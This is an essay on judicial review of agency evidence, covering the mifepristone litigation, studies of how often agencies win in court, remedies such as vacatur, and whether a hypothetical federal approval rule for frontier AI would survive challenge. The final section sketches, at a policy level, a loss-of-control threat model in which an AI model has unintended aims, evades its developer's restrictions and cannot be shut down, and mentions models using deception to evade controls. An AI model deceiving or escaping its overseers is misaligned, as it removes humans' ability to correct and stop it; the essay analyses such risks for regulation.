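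The judges also faulted the FDA for citing studies of remote prescribing that it admitted were "not adequate" on their own to show that mailing the drug was safe. The admission weakens the FDA's case only somewhat, because an agency can combine several weak sources of evidence. But if the complication reports were unreliable, the FDA had to rely more on the studies.

The Supreme Court decided the case in 2024 without ruling on the evidence. It unanimously held that the doctors lacked standing because they neither prescribed nor took mifepristone.

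### Louisiana's challenge to remote prescribing

Louisiana, which bans most abortions, sued over the 2023 decision in October 2025. To establish standing, it pointed to the roughly 1,000 abortions a month that mifepristone causes in the state, and to $92,000 that Medicaid had paid for two women's emergency care. By then, the FDA's new leaders had promised to review the drug's safety, citing a "lack of adequate consideration" behind the earlier approvals. In court, the agency asked the judge to wait for that review and did not defend its 2023 reasoning.

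In April 2026, Judge David Joseph agreed to wait. He thought Louisiana would probably win, but the lack of data that undermined the FDA's decision also kept him from knowing whether patients needed an in-person visit. He called his court "ill-equipped" to decide.

The Fifth Circuit suspended the 2023 decision on May 1. In *State of Louisiana v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan repeated the court's earlier objections to the missing reports and inadequate studies. Danco, which makes the drug, argued that manufacturers must still report the complications they know about. Duncan answered that Danco has no direct contact with patients and little ability to track what happens to them. He also reasoned that if a promise to reconsider were enough, an agency could put off review of an unlawful rule indefinitely.

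Duncan's reasoning was weakest where he invoked the public's interest in "not exposing women to unsafe medical procedures", because the FDA's failure to show that remote prescribing is safe doesn't show that it is unsafe. He also gave weight to the admission by the agency's new leaders, but they made it more than two years after the FDA's decision, and their low opinion of the record added no new evidence.

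After the drug's manufacturers went to the Supreme Court, Justice Alito temporarily preserved access on May 4 and again on May 11, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court preserves telehealth access to abortion pill mifepristone pending appeal* (2026). On May 14, in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026), the full Court put the Fifth Circuit's order on hold for the rest of the appeal. The Court gave no reasons, so its order offers little insight into the science. Justices Thomas and Alito dissented. Alito thought the manufacturers had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm, partly because the FDA seemed unlikely to start enforcing the old requirement.

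A new panel of the Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on September 9. *Appeals Court Skeptical That Louisiana Can Sue FDA Over Mifepristone* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that Judge Stephen Higginson counted six steps between the FDA's decision and Louisiana's costs. The FDA's lawyer argued only that the state lacked standing, and Higginson called it "very unsatisfactory" that the agency would give no opinion on its own rules. Yet *Louisiana Urges 5th Circuit To Stay Mifepristone REMS Pending Supreme Court Review* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes the acting attorney general telling Congress that the 2023 decision was "wrong". If the panel finds no standing, there will again be no final ruling on the evidence for remote prescribing.

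### The Virginia ruling

Abortion providers in Virginia, Kansas and Montana challenged the 2023 decision as too strict. The FDA had dropped the in-person visit, but prescribers still had to certify that they could date a pregnancy and arrange care for complications, and patients still had to sign a form about the risks. The FDA had also begun requiring that only certified pharmacies dispense the drug.

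On July 23, Judge Robert Ballou held in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that the FDA had not justified any of these restrictions. The statute allows such a restriction only if the drug would otherwise be too risky to stay on the market. The FDA had kept the patient form and the prescriber certification because its literature review found no evidence for removing them. Ballou thought this misplaced the burden of proof. The FDA argued that a different provision governs changes to existing restrictions. Which provision applies is a question of law, so under *Loper Bright* the judge had to decide it himself.

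He also objected to how the FDA had chosen its evidence. The agency had limited most of its review to "objective safety data", excluding the views of leading medical associations and research on how far patients travel, although the statute requires it to consider patients in rural areas. It made an exception for research on the number of prescribers and argued that more prescribers would make the form more necessary, but it had no evidence that they would make the drug riskier. In 2016 FDA reviewers had recommended dropping the form, and the commissioner had overruled them.

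One dispute was over whether the FDA should have considered a study of abortions in Ontario by Schummers and colleagues. The study found complications in 0.74 percent of abortions before mifepristone was available there, and in 0.69 percent after Canada allowed it without special restrictions. It appeared in December 2021, but the FDA had stopped collecting literature that July. In a parallel case in Washington State, Judge Thomas Rice accepted the FDA's explanation that without a cut-off date it "would never have completed its review", as Courthouse News reports. Ballou rejected that explanation because the study came out more than a year before the final decision and the FDA already knew of it from an abstract.

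Ballou was right that the FDA had time to read the Ontario study, but he seems to have overstated what it showed. The FDA had said that no study compared prescribers who met its qualifications with prescribers who didn't. Ballou wrote that this was true only because the FDA had excluded the Ontario study. That study compared a period before mifepristone was available with a later period of unrestricted use. It is good evidence that the drug was safe in Ontario without the restrictions, but it does not compare the two groups of prescribers.

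Ballou's comparison with Korlym has a similar weakness. Korlym is mifepristone at a higher dose, which patients take for longer to treat a hormonal disorder, and the FDA approved it without special restrictions. Ballou presumed that these patients face the same risks of bleeding and infection. But those risks come largely from ending a pregnancy, and the FDA had found that few Korlym patients would be pregnant. His argument that the FDA should have explained why it treated the two drugs differently is stronger, since the statute directs the agency to treat drugs with similar risks consistently.

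Five courts have now assessed the 2023 decision.

| Court | Date | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern District of Washington | July 2025 | The FDA reasonably kept the remaining restrictions |
| District of Hawaii | October 2025 | The FDA did not adequately explain the remaining restrictions |
| Western District of Louisiana | April 2026 | The FDA probably lacked support for ending the in-person visit |
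| Fifth Circuit | May 2026 | The FDA probably lacked support for ending the in-person visit |
| Western District of Virginia | July 2026 | The FDA did not justify the remaining restrictions |

The courts in Hawaii and Virginia left the restrictions in force while the FDA reconsiders them. In a *Joint Status Report* (2026) filed in August, both sides in Virginia agreed that the decision should go back to the FDA. They disagreed only about whether Ballou should keep supervising the case.

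### When a court substitutes its own judgment

The Fifth Circuit and Ballou could both be right about the FDA's explanation, because an agency can have too little evidence to drop one restriction and also too little to keep another. They are harder to reconcile on the burden of proof. The statute allows restrictions such as the in-person visit only if they are necessary. On Ballou's reading, the FDA would have needed evidence to keep the visit requirement, whereas the Fifth Circuit expected evidence to remove it. If the data are missing, the requirement ends under Ballou's reading but stays under the Fifth Circuit's.

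Each judge also went beyond the question of whether the FDA had explained itself. Duncan wrote of unsafe procedures, while Ballou wrote of "the proven safety of mifepristone". Their wording suggests how each would decide if he ran the FDA.

A useful way to tell review from substitution is to ask whether the agency could reach the same result again with a better explanation or better data. Ballou's ruling allows that, and so did the Fifth Circuit's objection about the missing reports, which takes no medical training to follow. It also matters whose evidence the judge relies on. Kacsmaryk substituted his own judgment when he used blog posts and an unreliable study to support his own account of the drug's dangers. Ballou came closer to substitution when he drew his own medical inference about Korlym than when he asked why the FDA had ignored rural patients.

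Korman's 2013 order fails the first test because it left the FDA no choice. But he was enforcing the conclusion of the FDA's own scientists, whom the Secretary had overruled, and he had already given the agency one chance to reconsider. That makes his order easier to defend than one based on a judge's reading of the studies, though it is a poor model for cases without that history.

Courts can also err by deferring too soon. Whole Woman's Health Alliance's *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) argued that the Washington court had accepted the FDA's judgment without first checking that the agency had reasoned properly. That complaint has some force because Rice accepted the cut-off date without requiring the FDA to explain why it couldn't consider an important study in the following year.

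The FDA's own review may eventually replace the 2023 decision. Alito wrote that the review was unlikely to finish in 2026, and cited evidence that the agency's leaders had told staff to delay it for at least six months. Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Rules That FDA's Mifepristone Restrictions Are Excessive, Unscientific and Unlawful* relays a report that the commissioner at the time wanted the review to end after the midterm elections. If the FDA restores the in-person visit, the agency will have to explain under *Fox* why it no longer accepts its earlier findings that patients can do without one. Challengers will probably cite the reported delay as a sign of politics, as they did with Plan B, but they would have to show that politics affected the FDA's conclusion and not just its timing.

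## How often agencies lose, and what happens to the rule

Four of the five courts that assessed the FDA's 2023 decision on mifepristone ruled against the agency. That record is a poor guide to how often agencies lose, because disputes become famous when agencies lose or nearly lose. Researchers have counted outcomes across hundreds of cases, but their estimates of how often agencies win range from about 16 to 81 percent.

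### Most rules never reach a judge

In *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto examined all 1,870 "major" rules, mostly ones with large economic effects, that agencies issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration. Challengers sued over 397 of them. Courts had ruled on 320, and 49 percent of those survived completely. The other 163 or so, roughly 9 percent of all the major rules, lost at least in part.

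The chance of a lawsuit varies greatly by agency. Challengers contested 18 percent of the Department of Health and Human Services' major rules in court and 76 percent of the EPA's. Agencies have also fared worse in court over time. Courts fully upheld 63 percent of the Clinton administration's challenged rules and 31 percent of the first Trump administration's. An early count put the Biden administration's rate at about 40 percent.

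The EPA's success rate depends heavily on how researchers count mixed results, in which a court strikes down part of a rule or different courts disagree about it. Of the EPA's challenged major rules, 36 percent survived completely. The figure is just over 62 percent if mixed results count in the agency's favor, including those in which the court sent the rule back but left it in force. The higher figure is often closer to what companies experience. For example, if a court cancels one of a rule's ten pollution limits, companies still have to meet the other nine.

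A rule that nobody challenges isn't necessarily sound. In *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (2012), Wagner studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants and found that courts had reviewed only 8 percent of them. Public-interest groups won nearly all the cases they brought, but regulated companies and EPA officials had worked out the details of most of the rules with no input from anyone else. Wagner suspects that the threat of expensive litigation gives industry leverage before a rule is final. If an agency weakens a rule to avoid a lawsuit, the rule will look like a success in these statistics.

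### Why the win rates disagree

The traditional estimate is that agencies win about 70 percent of the time. Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, cites one review of earlier studies that arrived at that average and another that found a range of 64 to 81 percent. But many of the cases in such studies aren't about rules. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, reviewed 2,325 cases from 1965 to the late 1980s, and only about 9 percent of the challenges they found in 1984–85 were to rules. Most of the others concerned individual decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The win rate counts each of those decisions as much as a national safety standard.

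The difference shows up even within a single agency. Schroeder and Glicksman (2001) found in *Chevron, State Farm, and EPA in the Courts of Appeals* that the EPA won 67 percent of 336 appeals court decisions between January 1991 and August 1999. In the 111 cases about rules, the courts completely upheld the agency in only 53 percent, close to the 49 percent that Dimenstein and colleagues found for all agencies.

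Davis Noll's own figure is much lower. In 278 challenges to the first Trump administration's agency actions, she found that the administration won 65, or 23 percent. Unlike earlier researchers, she counted it as a loss when an agency withdrew its action after being sued, but leaving those cases out raises the figure only to 26 percent. Agencies lost most often because they had exceeded their legal authority. In other cases, they had skipped the comment process or ignored the benefits of the rules they were repealing. Her result is probably a better guide to how courts treat hasty deregulation than to how they treat new safety rules.

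Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, reports the lowest win rate for agencies. She found that in the six months after the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, lower federal courts invalidated new rules almost 84 percent of the time but upheld other agency actions more than 60 percent of the time. Her sample includes only cases that cited *Loper Bright*, so it leaves out most disputes in which nobody questioned the statute's meaning.

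Counting only opinions that cite *Loper Bright* can greatly overstate how often agencies lose. Suppose companies challenge 100 rules. Thirty cases depend on the meaning of a statute, and the courts strike down 24 of those rules. The other 70 depend on evidence, and the courts strike down 21. Agencies have lost 45 percent of the cases, but a researcher who selects cases this way will mostly find the first 30 and report a loss rate of about 80 percent. Craig also notes that many of the rules in her sample would have been vulnerable under the old law.

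Even a perfect count of agencies' wins and losses would be hard to interpret, because agencies and challengers adapt to the courts. *Deference Realities* (2026) covers about 500,000 published cases since 1875 and finds no consistent link between how much deference the law required and how often agencies won. One possible reason is that agencies take more legal risks when they expect deference, which would keep their win rate steady even if deference affected how courts ruled.

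Companies may also bring weak cases because delay saves them money. If a rule would cost an industry $50 million a year, a 10 percent chance of delaying it for a year is worth $5 million, which could easily exceed the legal fees. To reduce this kind of bias, Schroeder and Glicksman looked at 75 important EPA rules, whether or not anyone had sued. They counted 132 places where the agency had deliberately interpreted a statute. Courts rejected eight of those interpretations, or 6 percent.

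### Challenges to the science

Most of these figures show little about how courts treat scientific evidence. Craig's cases mainly concern legal authority. Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* found that appeals courts upheld 71 percent of 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes from 2003 to 2013, but this finding also mainly concerns legal authority. The overall rates from Davis Noll and from Dimenstein and colleagues combine legal, procedural and factual defeats.

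Schroeder and Glicksman counted scientific disputes separately and found that the EPA lost 22 percent of 105 challenges to its scientific judgments in the 1990s, compared with 15 percent of 33 in 1986–87, though the increase could be due to chance. In the 1990s, environmental groups won 32 percent of their challenges and industry won 19 percent. Environmental groups may bring only their stronger cases, because they have less money for experts and usually gain nothing from delay, so their higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean judges favored them.

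The success rate also depended heavily on the argument.

| Argument against the EPA's science | Cases raising it | Cases in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation was inadequate | 22 | 20 |
| The public had inadequate notice | 24 | 12 |
| The factual basis was insufficient | 35 | 14 |
| The EPA failed to respond to comments | 16 | 3 |
| It failed to consider relevant factors | 36 | 5 |
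| It failed to consider alternatives | 10 | 1 |
| It considered irrelevant factors | 10 | 0 |

The figure for inadequate explanations probably makes that argument look stronger than it is, because a judge who dislikes an agency's reasoning for almost any reason can call it badly explained. Still, Schroeder and Glicksman found that judges were reluctant to decide whether one set of data was better than another, and more willing to overrule the EPA when a conclusion had no support or a step in its reasoning was missing. The individual cases on reactors, chemicals and consumer products mostly fit that pattern.

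The EPA's national air standards are the best evidence that agencies can improve their chances. Fisher and colleagues list all 15 court decisions on the science behind those standards through 2014. The EPA won four of the first eight outright. From 2010 it won six of seven and lost part of the other, over an ozone standard meant to protect things other than human health. Fisher and colleagues link the change to the agency's clearer explanations of how it weighs evidence, which date from reforms that began in 2006. An agency with an even chance in each case would win at least six of seven about 6 percent of the time, so luck is a possible but not very likely explanation. The judges or the strength of the challenges may also have changed.

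Judges' politics matter too. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) studied votes on whether decisions by the EPA and the federal labor board were arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to reject conservative decisions than liberal ones, and Republican appointees showed the opposite pattern. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (2009), by the same two scholars, reports that the effect was strongest when one party had appointed all the judges on a panel. Miles and Sunstein suggested that courts might soften hard-look review. The law professor Peter Strauss replied that judges' politics would influence their decisions under any doctrine, and that *State Farm* sets out a more reasonable relationship between courts and agencies than Miles and Sunstein acknowledged.

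Dimenstein and colleagues found that Republican and Democratic appointees upheld major rules equally often, which is consistent with Miles and Sunstein's findings. If each group sees equal numbers of rules it likes and dislikes, and upholds 70 percent of those it likes and 40 percent of those it dislikes, each will uphold 55 percent overall. Challengers seem to understand that the choice of court matters. They filed over half of their challenges to Clinton-era major rules in the D.C. Circuit. Under President Biden, they filed almost 40 percent of their challenges to major rules in the Fifth Circuit or one of its trial courts.

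### Canceling a rule or sending it back

A court that finds a defect in a rule must also decide what happens to the rule while the agency responds. The usual remedy is vacatur, which cancels the rule for everyone. The alternative is remand without vacatur, where the court sends the rule back to the agency to fix but leaves it in force.

Courts usually choose between these remedies using two factors from *Allied-Signal v. NRC*, a 1993 decision of the D.C. Circuit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had charged annual fees to the companies it regulated without adequately explaining why it exempted some and not others. The court considered how serious the defect was, and therefore how much doubt it cast on the agency's choice, and how disruptive it would be to cancel a rule that the agency might soon reinstate. The judges thought the commission might be able to justify its fees, and canceling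 them would have meant refunding money it might never recover, so they left the fees in place.

Suppose the solvent agency issues a safety rule requiring ventilation in 40 storage depots. Its engineers modeled how vapor collects in ordinary depots, but eight of the 40 are twice as tall, and the agency never answered a comment pointing this out. The agency needs two years to run new models and take comments. It estimates that each depot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year and that ventilation cuts this by 90 percent.

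The agency can probably fix the defect, since vapor may behave differently in a taller building but is unlikely to be harmless there. Ventilation would cut the chance of at least one explosion over the two years from about 8 percent to about 0.8 percent. If running the fans costs $100,000 per depot each year, leaving the rule in force costs the industry $8 million. A judge who accepts these figures would probably leave the rule in force, or cancel it only for the eight tall depots.

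The result would be different if the agency had never shown that the vapor could ignite at the temperatures found in depots. That defect would undermine both the whole rule and the estimate of what would happen without it, because the 1 in 1,000 figure assumes that an explosion is possible. If a court doubts that a danger exists, the agency can't rely much on that danger as a reason not to cancel its rule.

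Whether a court cancels a rule or leaves it in force while the agency rewrites it, the result can last much longer than judges expect. In July 2008 the D.C. Circuit canceled an EPA rule on power plant pollution that drifts across state lines. In December it decided instead to leave the rule in force until the EPA could replace it, and the replacement did not take effect until 2015. Canceling a rule can leave people without protection for just as long. Wagner found that the EPA had not replaced most of the air-toxics rules that courts had canceled.

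A successful challenge also doesn't guarantee a different policy. Schuck and Elliott found that challengers got a major change in the agency's position in only about 40 percent of the cases that courts sent back.

### Stays before judgment

A challenger can ask a court to suspend a rule while the court decides whether it is lawful. Section 705 of the APA allows courts to do this to prevent irreparable injury. Judges consider whether the challenger is likely to win, what harm it would suffer without the suspension, and how suspending the rule would affect other people and the public interest.

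A stay can decide the outcome in practice. In 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the power plant rule at issue in *West Virginia* before any lower court had ruled on whether it was lawful. The rule never took effect, although the Court did not rule against the EPA until 2022.

Rules against rare disasters may be especially vulnerable at this stage. A six-month stay of the ventilation rule would certainly save the industry $2 million, and would raise the chance of an explosion by just under 2 percentage points. A judge could easily treat the added risk as remote, although it might outweigh the savings if an explosion would kill many people. The agency would therefore need to present its estimate of the danger at the start of the case.

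### Whether courts may leave an unlawful rule in force

Under Section 706 of the APA, a court "shall" hold unlawful and "set aside" arbitrary agency action. Judge Raymond Randolph of the D.C. Circuit argued in *Checkosky v. SEC* (1994) that this wording makes vacatur mandatory. There is also a practical argument for his position, because an agency whose defective rule stays in force has little reason to hurry to fix it, and the company that defeated the rule in court must keep complying with it.

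Judge Laurence Silberman replied in the same case that a court may not be able to tell from a poor explanation whether a decision is arbitrary. The court can then, in his view, ask for a better explanation without having found the decision unlawful. Other defenders of the practice say that courts have traditionally had discretion over remedies and that Congress did not clearly remove it.

Silberman's answer works well for the tall depots but not for a rule that exceeds the agency's legal authority, because no further explanation could fix such a rule. Courts can reduce delay by setting a deadline, as the Fifth Circuit did with the SEC's buyback rule.

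The Virginia court left the defective restrictions on mifepristone in force, but the Supreme Court's recent decisions could make judges less willing to do this. *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* argues that the Court increasingly treats an agency's explanation as a way for the public to hold officials accountable, and that this could undermine remand without vacatur. If officials must give their real reasons when they act, enforcing a rule while they look for better reasons is harder to justify.

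### Whether vacatur can protect everyone

Some judges worry instead that vacatur does too much. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. As the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) explains, the Court held that federal courts can't issue an injunction broader than the parties need for complete relief. The majority expressly left open whether the APA allows courts to vacate rules. Sohoni (2026) lists routes that could still lead to much the same result as a nationwide injunction, including universal remedies under the APA, class actions and suits by associations.

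Lower courts have continued to use vacatur. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) reported in January that trial courts can still block rules for everyone, either by setting them aside or by suspending them before judgment. But in September Judge Kathryn Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, concluded that vacatur is probably unconstitutional. *District Court Declares Vacatur (Likely) Unconstitutional* (Blackman 2026) quotes her view that erasing a regulation would be inconsistent with the limited power of the courts. She reads "set aside" to mean that a judge should disregard an unlawful rule when deciding a particular case.

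The history is also disputed. Ilan Wurman traces the phrase "set aside" to two laws that Congress passed on the same day in 1938 (*Wurman on "Set Aside"*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). One of them let courts set aside a regulation only as it applied to the person who had sued. That may show how people understood such a remedy, but it also shows that Congress knew how to write the limit, which it left out of the APA.

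The justices are divided over vacatur, which Justice Kavanaugh has defended and Justice Gorsuch has questioned. The Court declined to settle the question in *United States v. Texas* (2023), according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the Trump administration has now asked the justices to decide it.

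If the Court ended universal vacatur, a company that owned 12 of the 40 depots could win its case and turn off its fans, while the other 28 depots would still have to run theirs. The other owners would have a strong reason to sue, or to bring one case through their trade association. If people living near the depots sued because they thought the rule was too weak, a court couldn't easily protect them without changing what the depots must do. A post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, proposes that courts vacate a rule only when an injured plaintiff can't get complete relief otherwise. This would help the neighbors, but most companies challenging a rule would win relief only for themselves.

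## Whether a rule against catastrophic AI risk would survive

A federal safety rule for AI would face most of these legal tests at once. Under a hypothetical rule, an office in the Commerce Department tests frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable in existence. The tests cover biology, hacking and working for long periods without supervision. If a model scores above a set threshold, the developer needs the office's approval before releasing it. The office's reasons are that someone might use the model to carry out an attack that kills very large numbers of people, or that the model might act against its developer's wishes in ways that nobody can stop. A developer then challenges the rule in court.

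### The challengers' argument

The developer's lawyers would probably attack the evidence roughly like this:

1. An agency may restrict a product only if it shows that the product poses a real risk.
2. No AI model has ever caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether one could.
3. A prediction without past cases or agreement among experts is speculation.
4. The office has therefore not shown a real risk, and its rule is arbitrary.

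The statute determines whether the office must show a real risk. The office always has to explain why it acted, but explaining a concern is easier than proving a danger. The word "real" is also ambiguous. A 1 in 500 chance of a terrible attack is a real risk, even though the attack probably won't happen.

The lack of past catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. The rule covers models more capable than those used so far, so most of the record concerns different products. Even for existing models the record is short, and, as with the solvent depots, a few years without a disaster can't rule out a high risk. In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit made a similar point about new hazards. But the office can't estimate the danger from a record with no catastrophes either, so it needs other evidence.

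Disagreement among experts doesn't defeat a rule by itself. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), opponents of a federal dam cited new documents suggesting that it would harm fish more than the Army Corps of Engineers had predicted. The Corps's experts disagreed. The Supreme Court held that an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its qualified experts, even if a judge finds the other side more persuasive. The Commerce office could rely on *Marsh* if it employed such experts and answered their critics. The case is less helpful if the dispute is over whether a danger exists at all, since the experts in *Marsh* disagreed only about how much harm the dam would do.

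The developer is right that some predictions are speculation. Courts haven't required past instances of the harm or a scientific consensus, but they have rejected predictions that lacked support at an important step, as when the EPA modeled a solid as a gas. A court would therefore probably ask what evidence connects a model's release to a disaster, and that evidence is different for attacks and for loss of control.

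### Attacks with a model's help

The office could reason from past attempts at mass-casualty attacks. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. It had also tried and failed to use biological weapons. The office would cite the cult as evidence that such groups exist and that a lack of skill holds them back. The developer would reply that the cult failed at practical laboratory work, which a model's written advice may do little to improve.

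Suppose the office estimates that five groups a year seriously try to make a weapon that could kill 100,000 people, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. It tests a model and concludes that unrestricted access would raise each group's chance to 5 in 10,000. Unrestricted access would then add about a 1 in 500 chance of such an attack each year (five groups times 4 in 10,000), or 200 expected deaths a year.

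A judge could doubt any of these figures, but the office can gather evidence about them. Police and intelligence agencies know something about how many groups have tried, and researchers can test whether a model helps people do difficult technical work. If the office published its figures and answered serious criticism of them, a court would have good reason to defer.

### Loss of control

The office has much less evidence when it predicts that a model could escape human control. It has to argue that a developer could train a model with aims the developer didn't intend, that the developer wouldn't notice them, that the model could get around its restrictions, that people couldn't then shut it down, and that many people would die as a result. Experiments may support the early steps, but nobody has observed the later ones.

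Small disagreements about each step make the final estimate very uncertain. If two experts differ by a factor of five on each of the five steps, their estimates of the overall risk can differ by a factor of more than 3,000. If the office averaged the two estimates, the result would depend mostly on the higher one.

A court that followed *Ethyl* might still accept the loss-of-control finding if the office set out each step and admitted which ones rested on judgment. A court that followed *MetLife*, the insurance case, would want to know how the harm would come about and how large it would be. The finding would be much more vulnerable under that approach, especially if the office inferred a risk of human extinction from a laboratory experiment without explaining the steps in between.

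The office should therefore say that each danger would justify the rule by itself, and explain why. Otherwise, a court that accepted the finding on attacks but rejected the one on loss of control might not know whether the office would have issued the rule for attacks alone. Under *Chenery*, the court couldn't let the office's lawyers supply the answer, and it would probably send the whole rule back to the office.

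### Whether approval before release fits the danger

Requiring approval before release makes sense as a way to prevent attacks, because most attackers can't use a model until its developer makes it available. It is less suited to preventing loss of control, because a model could escape during training or while the developer's own staff were using it, and the hypothetical rule covers neither situation.

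This gap would give the developer a good argument under *State Farm*, which requires an agency to consider important aspects of the problem and connect its findings to its choice. The office could answer that a widely used model has more opportunities to cause harm, and that developers will fix problems earlier if they know the government will look for them. Both answers are reasonable, but the office has to give them when it issues the rule, and it also has to explain why the rule doesn't cover internal use.

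The office also needs to explain its threshold. A court would probably accept a score of 70 instead of 65 if the evidence supported that range, but the office should let developers show that a high-scoring model is harmless. The EPA lost the case about the solid partly because it applied its model inflexibly.

Normal rulemaking may also be too slow for AI, as Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D*, though they support government approval of AI models. If a rule takes two years to write and a new generation of models arrives every six months, the agency will be using tests its scientists designed for models four generations older.

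### The rule under four statutes

Congress could authorize the rule in several ways, and its choice of words might decide the case. The table gives a rough forecast for four possible wordings, assuming the office has explained its decision well.

| Wording of the statute | Finding on attacks | Finding on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| "significant risk" | Could survive if the court counts total deaths | Would probably fail |
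| "unreasonable risk", with costs weighed | Depends on how much the model helps attackers and on the alternatives | Would probably fail by itself |
| "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | Would probably survive | Could go either way |
| A duty to evaluate models, with no risk finding | Unnecessary for testing | Unnecessary for testing |

If the statute said "significant risk", judges would probably look to *Benzene*. The office's estimate of 200 deaths a year in a country of 330 million people works out to only about a 1 in 37,000 risk of death per person over 45 years, so the office would have to persuade the court to count total deaths instead of individual risk. It might also have to show that a significant risk probably exists. It could show this for attacks if it had good evidence that the model helps attackers. For loss of control, the office would probably lose if most experts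 thought the danger was probably imaginary, even if they weren't sure.

An "unreasonable risk" statute that weighs costs would require more calculation. Suppose approval would prevent half of the 200 deaths and cost $1 billion a year in testing and delayed releases. If the office values each life at $13 million, the benefits are $1.3 billion and the rule passes. But if the model raises each group's chance of success to 3 in 10,000 instead of 5, the benefits fall to $650 million and the rule fails. The case could depend on an estimate that would remain uncertain even after careful experiments.

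The office could try to make up the $350 million shortfall with the benefits of preventing a loss of control. If such a disaster would kill 10 million people, the rule would have to reduce its yearly probability by only about three in a million. A judge could not tell whether the rule does that, and might suspect the office had chosen the disaster to justify the cost.

The developer would also propose a milder rule, such as making companies test their models and publish the results. If that would save 80 lives a year for $200 million, also requiring approval would save another 20 for $800 million, or $40 million per life. The Fifth Circuit rejected the EPA's ban on asbestos pipe, which had a similar cost per life.

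Of the wordings that require a risk finding, the Clean Air Act's "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" would help the office most. Under *Ethyl*, the office could rely on a smaller chance of harm if the harm were greater. The evidence on attacks would probably be enough to support a finding. A court's ruling on a loss-of-control finding is harder to predict, because *Ethyl* concerned a metal that everyone agreed was poisonous and the court didn't decide how remote a danger could be and still justify a rule. If Congress wrote "likely to endanger" instead, a court following *Maine Lobstermen's* would probably reject both findings.

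Finally, Congress could order the office to evaluate every model above the threshold without first finding a risk. The developer's main argument would then be weak, because Congress would already have decided that the models were worth testing. The court would ask only whether the tests were reasonable. But the office couldn't refuse to approve a model without a further provision authorizing it to do so in specified circumstances, and that provision would probably require a finding about the particular model. Such a finding should be easier to defend than a general forecast, since the office would have that model's test results.

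### The bills before Congress

None of the main proposals in Congress had become law by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with colleagues from both parties on July 23 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, says the version introduced that day would let a cabinet secretary suspend a model's development or deployment.

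The sponsors developed the bill from a longer discussion draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state laws in California and New York. The draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, which would help an agency act on near misses. But unlike the state laws, the definition leaves out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. Reports of such cases would be some of the most useful evidence on loss of control.

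Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival proposals have emerged. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

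The MONITOR Act comes closest to the hypothetical rule, but Congress itself would be requiring approval, and courts don't review acts of Congress for arbitrariness. A developer could still bring constitutional claims, but it couldn't argue that the record lacked enough evidence to justify an approval system. It would have to challenge a refusal to approve its own model.

Congress could also make the developer prove that its model is safe, as it does with new drugs. Gaps in the evidence would then count against the developer. The FDA benefited from this in the 2025 e-cigarette case. A developer might find it impossible to prove that a model will never escape control, so Congress would need to specify in the statute how much proof is enough.

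Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would probably have to defend decisions to block particular models. The SAFE AI Act's capability limits would be harder to support with evidence, because they would apply to models that don't exist yet. In each case, the outcome in court would depend largely on what an official must find before acting and whether Congress set a special standard of review.

Companies understand how much the wording matters. In October, a draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

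### If Congress passes nothing

An agency might try to issue the hypothetical rule under an existing law. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplies for national defense, to make companies report on their largest models. Requiring approval before release would go much further, and a developer could argue that the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress.

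The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) to block an OSHA rule that would have required about 84 million workers to get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take weekly tests. The virus had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, but the majority objected that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace dangers, not over a risk that people also faced at home and at sports events. On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court let the government require vaccination for staff at health facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. Congress had told the health secretary to set conditions that protect those facilities' patients, and the Court thought the requirement fit that power.

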